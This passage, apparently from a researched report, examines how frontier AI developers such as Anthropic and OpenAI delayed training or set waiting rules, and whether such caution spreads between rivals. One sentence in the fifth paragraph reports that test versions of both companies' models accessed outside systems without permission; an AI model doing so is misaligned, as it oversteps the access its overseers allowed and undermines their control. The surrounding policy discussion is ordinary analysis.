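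Anthropic may lose less time than the full length of the delay. Its smaller research runs continued and will make up some of that time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic also said it would extend the delay if its security was not good enough by January. Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were to follow.

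Outsiders can't verify much of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and Anthropic alone decides when its preparations are adequate. But the blog accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October prospectus, where a false statement could have legal consequences.

Amodei added a rule that Anthropic will wait two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. He wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. If only one developer waited 90 days, it could lose most of a typical lead over its American rivals, whereas a law would delay them all equally.

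Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own statement a few hours after Amodei's second essay. They proposed flexible limits on how much more intelligent than humans an AI system could become, according to UA.News. This proposal was different from the specific commitment Altman had matched in September.

### What these episodes can show

Caution sometimes spreads between developers. Amodei says that when a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies usually become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but worries that candidates may name a practice just to please Anthropic. He also objects that Anthropic's example encourages rivals to race as well as to adopt its safeguards.

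It is hard to tell whether one developer imitated another or both responded to the same events. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in 2026 that test versions of their models had accessed outside systems without permission. Each might have tightened its security even if the other had done nothing. No episode has a control case, such as an autumn in which OpenAI trained without interruption and everything else stayed the same.

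Most of the developers also held back when they had little to lose. OpenAI withheld a version of GPT-2 that turned out to be barely more convincing than the one already public, and it still had GPT-6 Astra to sell when it shelved that model's successor. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning its training delay became news, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day. Mythos may be an exception, if Amodei is right about how much of its lead Anthropic gave up.

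A pause of a few weeks also leaves most of a developer's position intact. Its staff stay, its customers keep using the current model, and it keeps paying for its chips. Over a year or two, it would probably lose some staff, customers and chips to its rivals, which would help them, but they would also have no new models from it to learn from. A six-week delay is too short to show which effect would be larger.

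Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks international agreement is probably necessary. He wants developers to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious, and then to negotiate. None of the episodes since 2019 has tested a pause in development lasting anywhere near that many years. Google's caution over LaMDA lasted longest, at about 18 months, but Google continued its research throughout and became less restrained soon after a competitor released a popular product.
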